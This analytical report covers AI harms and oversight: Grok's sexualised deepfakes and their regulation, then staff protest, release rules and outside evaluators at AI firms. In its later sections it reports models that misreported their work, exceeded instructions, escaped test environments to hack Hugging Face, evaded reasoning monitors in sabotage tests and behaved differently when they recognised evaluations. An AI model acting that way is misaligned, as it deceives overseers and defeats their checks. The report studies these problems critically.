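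The fall in the share probably understates how far public abuse on X fell, because the total number of images fell too. Suppose Grok's account went from 500,000 images a day, half of them sexualised, to 50,000 a day, a tenth of them sexualised. The share would fall by 80%, but the number of sexualised images would fall by 98%, from 250,000 a day to 5,000.

AI Forensics could measure only what Grok posted on X. On Grok's own website and app, people could still make far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. These images are private, so outsiders can't count them or tell how many people moved there from X. The victim of a private image may be spared public humiliation, unless its maker posts it somewhere else.

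Grok's problems with sexualised images continued for months. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, and that guides to bypassing the restrictions circulated openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

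### Whether the harm was unintended

Musk and X held users responsible. Musk said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. This denial was narrower than the accusation, which also covered images of children in underwear or sexual poses.

xAI has a weaker case for blaming users than most toolmakers do, because it ran Grok on its own servers and Grok's own account published the pictures. xAI also could not argue, as a paint maker might, that misuse is rare and unpreventable, because about half of the sampled images showed people in minimal attire and that share fell steeply within two weeks.

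Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

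X also stood to gain from the controversy. On 6 January its head of product said, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in the company's history. According to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites, French prosecutors suspected in March that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. Neither their suspicion nor the high engagement proves that anyone planned it.

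None of this shows that xAI wanted women and children to suffer. The dispute is whether it foresaw the harm and accepted it, or never considered it. A company can decide against building a filter without expecting millions of abusive images in nine days. But after the first few days of January, xAI knew about the harm, because victims were complaining publicly while their pictures were still on the site, and it still allowed subscribers to continue.

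Internal documents might settle what the company knew in December, but regulators have been slow. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was also still open at its last update in October, nine months after it began. By then Ofcom had dropped the questions about child users, at least for the time being, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not issued even provisional findings, though it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes Ofcom's warning that British law restricts what it can do about standalone chatbots. This may matter a good deal, since the most explicit images remained on Grok's own site and app.

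Lawsuits may cost companies more than regulation does. Clubic reports that SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can respond to such risks before a court rules, as Character.AI did when it ended open-ended chats for minors while families were suing it.

### Payment companies and Civitai

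Suppliers can act faster than regulators because they only have to end a contract. In 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai lost its card payment processor and turned to cryptocurrency. It also banned models of real people in May of that year. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes the ban as a response to expected legal scrutiny, so the payment company was probably not its only cause.

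The ban removed the models from the place where most people looked for them, but users moved thousands to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that other copies may remain on people's computers or circulate privately. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer abusive images afterwards.

Apple and Google have probably done better with their app stores. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, looked for apps made specifically for undressing people and found none in either store. The rule seems to have kept dedicated apps out, but Offlimits also found that Google's search engine led straight to lists of undressing websites, so people could still find similar tools in a few seconds.

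Advertising rules have achieved less. Meta blocked searches for words such as "nudify" and sued one company that advertised undressing tools, yet AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that the problem remained widespread.

### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025. Its closing notice said a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the rest of the notice, which gave data loss as a reason and said the site would not return. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing such images. Some reporters suspected a connection, but the provider's reasons are not public.

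Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured what happened next on 4chan and on two large pornography forums that they call Websites A and B. They used a method called synthetic control. For each section that hosted sexual deepfakes, they found a weighted mix of other sections on the same site whose activity had followed the same path before the end of April 2025. They used that mix to estimate activity without the law and the closure, and compared the estimate with actual activity until the end of September.

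To see whether chance could explain a gap, they repeated the exercise for each of the other sections. The last column of the table gives the proportion of sections, including the one studied, that differed from their estimates by at least as much.

| Forum section | Average weekly posts compared with the estimate | Sections with as sharp a departure |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more | 1 in 10 |
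| Website A, AI and fakes | 737 more | 1 in 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 more | 1 in 51 |
| Website B, fakes | 17 more | 23 in 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | 65 fewer | 8 in 48 |

Activity rose in the forum sections where the results were clearest. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity moved rather than shrank, and they saw no sign that the forums were taking anything down.

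The evidence that activity did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that it moved to other sites. The study didn't follow individual users from MrDeepFakes to the other sites. On Website A the rise began in mid-March, weeks before the closure and around the time new British safety duties took effect. AI image tools were also improving quickly, which would increase posts in an AI section but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison. Website B's AI category includes pictures of people who don't exist, and its fakes and celebrities categories, which are closer to impersonation, showed no clear change.

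Still, the pattern fits earlier cases. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023) record in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* that MrDeepFakes itself opened eight days after Reddit removed its deepfake forum in 2018. That year the United States passed laws against sex trafficking, and two large advertising sites stopped operating. Within months, offshore sites had more sex advertisements and visits.

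Suppliers may have the least effect on deepfake sites when they cut them off one at a time. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) summarises a study of 88 sites that host sexual deepfakes. The study found that Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton were the sites' main suppliers of services such as hosting and email. If all five companies enforced their terms, many sites would have to find replacements at once. Google replied that it couldn't investigate without the specific domains, which the researchers could presumably provide.

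### Laws for users, platforms and developers

Most laws against sexual deepfakes apply to the people who make or publish them or to the sites that host them, and few apply to the people who build the tools.

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. Platforms had a year to set up a reporting system, and since May 2026 they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The study of MrDeepFakes' closure ended before this requirement began, so it doesn't measure the requirement's effect.

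The Act doesn't require anyone to build a safer image generator, and a developer whose model runs on a customer's computer has no post to remove. Grok is an awkward case because it both made the images and posted them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Fortune that this was the first time a platform itself had generated non-consensual pornography at scale.

Removal can also come too late. If an image gets half of its remaining views every 12 hours, about 94% of its views come in the first 48 hours. Victims must also find the image before they can report it. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women, although only eight had manipulated images live on a site. They want the EU to judge its rules by how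 much abuse those rules prevent, because counting removals only measures what happens after the harm.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, targeted the tools instead. In August 2024 he sued the operators of 16 popular undressing sites under laws that included California's ban on unfair business practices. By mid-2025, according to his office, ten sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. But a rough comparison between two different lists of sites gives no sign that the trade has shrunk. The 16 sites received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month, and the ten most popular undressing sites received more than 38 million in October 2026.

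An EU ban aimed directly at developers took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). It also covers child sexual abuse material. Developers must build in adequate safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse, before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

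Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. Most relied on a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent. When ten sites were given a realistic picture of an invented woman, none refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free. Because she isn't an identifiable person, the test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

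One day is too short to judge the EU's ban on AI nudification. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed, and that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of such tools. The fines are probably large enough. They can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, while Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole trade earned at most $36 million a year. The harder task is finding the operators, many of whom are outside the EU.

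### Objections to these rules

Small developers have reason to worry about the work these rules require. A filter takes about as much work to build for a hundred users as for a hundred million, and a volunteer who runs a small forum may not be able to answer every report within 48 hours. Large hosting sites could help by offering filters that small developers can share. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor what happens on other people's computers, and no court has yet decided whether a safeguard that any user can delete counts as adequate under the EU ban.

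Rules can also block lawful material. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that platforms will delete whatever somebody reports if they face penalties for leaving an image up but none for deleting a lawful one. Payment companies can restrict lawful material even more broadly, since when a site loses its processor, everyone who sells lawful work there is affected.

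The share of blocked requests that are harmless depends mainly on how people use the tool. Suppose a filter catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a million requests are abusive, it blocks 9,500 abusive requests and 19,800 harmless ones, so about two in three blocked requests are harmless. If half are abusive, as they may have been on Grok around New Year, it blocks 475,000 abusive requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so about 2% of blocked requests are harmless. Overblocking is therefore a serious objection to strict filters on ordinary photo editors, but a weak one for a tool that people use mainly to undress strangers.

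Some evidence also supports the objection that people will switch to downloadable models. At least two of the undressing sites that Mantzarlis examined sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a regulator closes those sites, somebody else can download the same model and start again, as people kept copying DeepNude after its developer withdrew it.

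But the wave of images on Grok is evidence that many people won't go to that trouble. Undressing sites and downloadable models were available throughout 2025, yet Grok's account posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. Many users probably asked for them because it was easy and others were doing it. If so, safeguards on a mass-market product should prevent more abuse than closing a specialist forum, whose members have already shown they will look for another.

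## What staff protest, company release rules and outside evaluators have changed

Regulators usually learn about a hazardous system after its release, but a company's own staff can see it months earlier, and the company can't build it without them. In recent years AI companies have also written rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, and have begun letting outside evaluators see more of their work. Staff, release rules and outside evaluators can each stop a release earlier than a court could, but all three depend on the company's cooperation.

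### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war". The New York Times published the letter in April 2018. About 4,000 people eventually signed it, roughly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company, and Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned.

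On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. According to Gizmodo, she said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms.

This is unusually good evidence that a protest changed a decision, because the executive who announced it cited the protest as a reason. But Google gave up little immediate revenue. It had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, less than 0.01% of its revenue the year before, although leaked emails showed that its sales team hoped the work would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. The effect on the military is unclear. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and in 2024 it gave the data company Palantir a $480 million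 contract for a system that grew out of Maven. Google's departure may have delayed the work, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. By then, protesting at Google had also become riskier. In April 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

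The most powerful staff protest in the AI industry was about who ran a company, not about stopping a hazardous system. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. AI companies can't ignore a threat by nearly all their staff to quit, but staff won't necessarily use that power to make a company more careful.

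### Who can afford to object

Most engineers with ethical concerns have much less power than that. For *It's about power* (2023), David Widder, Derrick Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21. The participants came from five continents and included contractors and people at nonprofits and firms outside the technology industry, where protests rarely make the news. The researchers asked them to name their own concerns instead of rating a list of principles. Some described simple bugs, while others objected to military work, surveillance or advertising, and a few doubted that their industry should exist.

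People often knew what was wrong but couldn't get it changed. An engineer who needs a job to keep a visa or support a family risks much more by objecting than a well-known researcher with savings and other offers. Organisations also rewarded people for finishing projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to recognise ethical problems isn't enough, and that they need more collective power to act on those they already see. That fits the weak results of ethics codes. Like other interview studies, theirs can't establish how common each concern is.

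A collective objection protects people partly by making it harder to punish anyone. If one engineer on a team of 50 refuses to work on a feature, the manager can reassign the work that afternoon. If 20 refuse, the feature will be late whatever the manager does. But each of the 20 would prefer somebody else to speak up first, so they may all keep their objections private.

### The resignations of 2026

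Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk at the time. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

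Neither resignation can be confidently linked to a decision about a particular model. The nearest candidate is Altman's suggestion to staff, around 11 September, that rival laboratories might coordinate a voluntary pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links the suggestion to former researchers' warnings and employees' resignations, but also to disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their test environments. Those security failures had already led OpenAI to pause some training in August, before Coxon left. Reports of Robinson's resignation appeared after OpenAI had dropped its next model, so they can't have prompted that decision, though he may have argued for it while he was there.

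Departures have changed company policy at least once. In May 2024, several safety researchers left OpenAI, and Vox reported that the company's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising it. OpenAI then released them from those terms. This removed a reason for former employees to keep quiet, though it didn't make any model safer.

Resigning also weakens opposition inside the company. Suppose 20 people on a team of 100 would oppose a risky release, and 10 of them leave. The share of the team that would oppose the next one falls from 20% to 11%, unless the company hires equally worried replacements. So people who answer Yoshua Bengio's call to leave AI companies need to do more good outside than they did as internal critics.

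### How a release rule works

A release rule is a condition, set in advance, that an AI system must meet before a company releases it. The rule needs a threshold, a test of whether the system meets it, and a named person or group with the power to act on the result. For example, a company might decide months before launch that an agent may misreport its own work in at most 1% of 2,000 test tasks. If the agent does so in 35 tasks, or 1.75%, the head of safety holds it back. If the company waited to set the threshold until it had announced a launch date, it might decide that 1.75% was acceptable.

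The rule can fail at any of these points. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released a flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. A company can also get a bad model through a noisy test by repeating it. If a model that ought to fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the company retests it after each of five small adjustments that don't help, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least once. Retesting is legitimate when the adjustments are real repairs, so the company should keep some tests back for a final check.

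OpenAI's main written rule, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, is that it won't release a model whose capabilities reach a "High" threshold in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but can't block a release by itself, because OpenAI's leaders "can approve or reject" its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

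This rule affected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In August the company found that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it slowed the release to add safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory delaying a model over cyber concerns. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

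The model came out two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI kept its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The threshold existed before the model did, and the company's actions followed from it. The rule delayed the launch by weeks and made it more restricted, as OpenAI had designed it to do, but it never committed the company to withholding a dangerous model for good.

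### Why OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short in internal safety tests. The Journal's article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), reports that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

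The obvious explanation is that the model broke a release rule. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible reasons to block a launch, and it appears to have done so. On 9 September it had also described a compulsory test of alignment (how well a model keeps to what people want from it), which Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

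But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a number that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and Jain's account makes the decision sound more like a judgement. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that she spoke of a "trade off" and of finding "the right line" between staying within a task's limits and giving up too easily when something goes wrong. Comparing a new model with the last one is sensible, but it doesn't set a fixed standard, so worse behaviour can gradually become acceptable, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. If each release were allowed to misreport its work 5% more often than the one before, the rate would be 63% higher after ten releases, though no single increase would look alarming.

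Concern about publicity could also have influenced the decision. In July some of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. A week before the decision became public, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the decision became public (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), and OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, so another misbehaving agent would have been very embarrassing. But OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal had reported it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A company looking mainly for good publicity would probably have announced it first,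 although Jain did give the Journal an interview.

Commercial considerations made the decision easier. OpenAI already had a strong product on sale in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old and in such demand that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI was also working on a more capable successor. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a hazard, and the developers interviewed at IBM paid most attention to risks that also made the product worse.

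The most likely explanation is that the test results gave real cause for alarm and OpenAI could act on them without giving up too much. The evidence can't show whether it would have made the same choice if a rival had just overtaken it and no replacement had been ready. A dated document with the threshold, the model's scores and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would come much closer to settling the question.

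### The model that came out instead

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, within seven weeks of its predecessor's planned October launch. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

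Failing to mention a missing file is a milder form of the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reason to release this model and not GPT-6.1 Astra, since the workplace results had improved and the company had found a partial remedy. But without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders can't tell how much better the released model is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that the released model still tended to go beyond what users wanted and called it "pretty misaligned". He is one critic, though he says most of the feedback he saw was negative.

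The model is also harder to check. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, describes both new models as harder to monitor than earlier ones in ordinary tests. In some sabotage tests, they more often evaded monitors that read only their written reasoning, though they rarely evaded monitors that saw everything they did. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This weakens any release rule based on test results, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass without behaving better in use.

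OpenAI has changed how it trains and monitors its models, as well as when it releases them. After the Hugging Face incident it paused training of models intended for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it was training models without internet access and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It also said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These are the company's own descriptions, but a company interested only in appearances could have found something cheaper than the new monitoring.

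### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, an independent evaluator, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

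OpenAI followed in mid-November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay a report.

Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power, because examiners have legal authority. A bank can't ask them to leave, and the regulator can order it to change. METR can only publish its findings and hope that somebody acts on them. Still, employee-like access is a big improvement on testing a finished model through the customer interface, since evaluators can see how the company monitors its agents and read about incidents it has never made public.

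Delays could matter more than redactions. Only 75 days separated the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If a review takes two months to write and the company then delays it by another month, readers will learn about a model the company has already replaced. Some delay is reasonable when a report describes a security flaw the company hasn't yet fixed, but a fixed maximum, such as 30 days, would prevent most abuse.

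Redactions do less damage when evaluators can say whether the missing material matters, because readers can then trust the public version without seeing the rest. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

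### What METR found and what Anthropic changed

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows why outside reviews are valuable. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

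An ordinary reader of the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was, and only someone with access to the private examples could tell. METR's reason for agreeing is also worrying. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, each more capable model removes some of that protection, and the safeguards could become inadequate without anyone weakening them.

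The clearest changes that can be linked to METR's reviews are revisions to documents. METR reviewed a version of Anthropic's sabotage report dated 11 February 2026, received a revised version on 3 March, and expected the company to update the public text to match (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, METR thought the evidence was mostly clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR described a similar sequence in May for a report on the risks of automated AI research. The order of events suggests that its comments led to the revisions. More accurate reports are useful because the public and other companies rely on them, but the weaknesses they describe, such as weak monitoring, still have to be fixed.

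It isn't yet clear what Anthropic has changed in response to the October review. The company announced METR's new access five days before METR published, so the published criticism can't have prompted that decision, although Anthropic may have known it was coming. Anthropic itself disclosed some of the lapses that outsiders now discuss. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists, among others, unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

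The effects of outside evaluation would be much easier to judge if companies published their response to each serious finding. They could state whether they accepted the criticism, what they changed, who was responsible and the deadline. The evaluator could then check the change six months later. If a company had accepted 20 findings but fixed only four of the problems, the record would show that giving evaluators access had revealed problems but done little to make the company's systems safer.

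### Rewriting the rules

The most serious objection to all these arrangements is that a company can change any rule that becomes inconvenient. Companies have loosened their rules, though they have also tightened them.

| Date | Company | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Ruled out AI for weapons and some surveillance | Tighter |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed those pledges | Looser |
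| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | Looser |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safeguards, but committed itself to regular risk reports with outside review | Both |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Tightened isolation and monitoring, and began rewriting its framework | Tighter |

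Anthropic's revision is the hardest to classify. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that stopping would help nobody while competitors carried on. That may be right, but Anthropic still weakened its promise under the pressure it was supposed to resist. But the new risk reports gave METR something specific to criticise in October. Anthropic had already tried the idea when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) alongside an internal review and one by METR.

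In these five well-known cases, companies tightened their rules after a protest or an accident and loosened them with competition in mind. Five cases are too few to prove a general pattern, and companies may tighten many smaller rules without making the news. Companies also need to be able to revise their rules. Persuasion may have been a poor category for OpenAI to track, for example, and a threshold written in 2023 can't anticipate everything a model does in 2026.

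Sunil reports that Kate Devlin of King's College London said after the GPT-6.1 Astra decision that technology companies, not regulators, still "get to decide what is safe". OpenAI agrees that this is a problem. Lehane wrote that leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" and called for compulsory national requirements.

Some laws already make it harder for companies to revise their safety rules quietly. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) has explained how its practices line up with that law and with the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The California law still allows a company to lower its standards, as long as it does so publicly. Legislators could go a little further by requiring a six-month delay before any looser threshold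 takes effect. A company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't loosen one to release a model that had just failed it.
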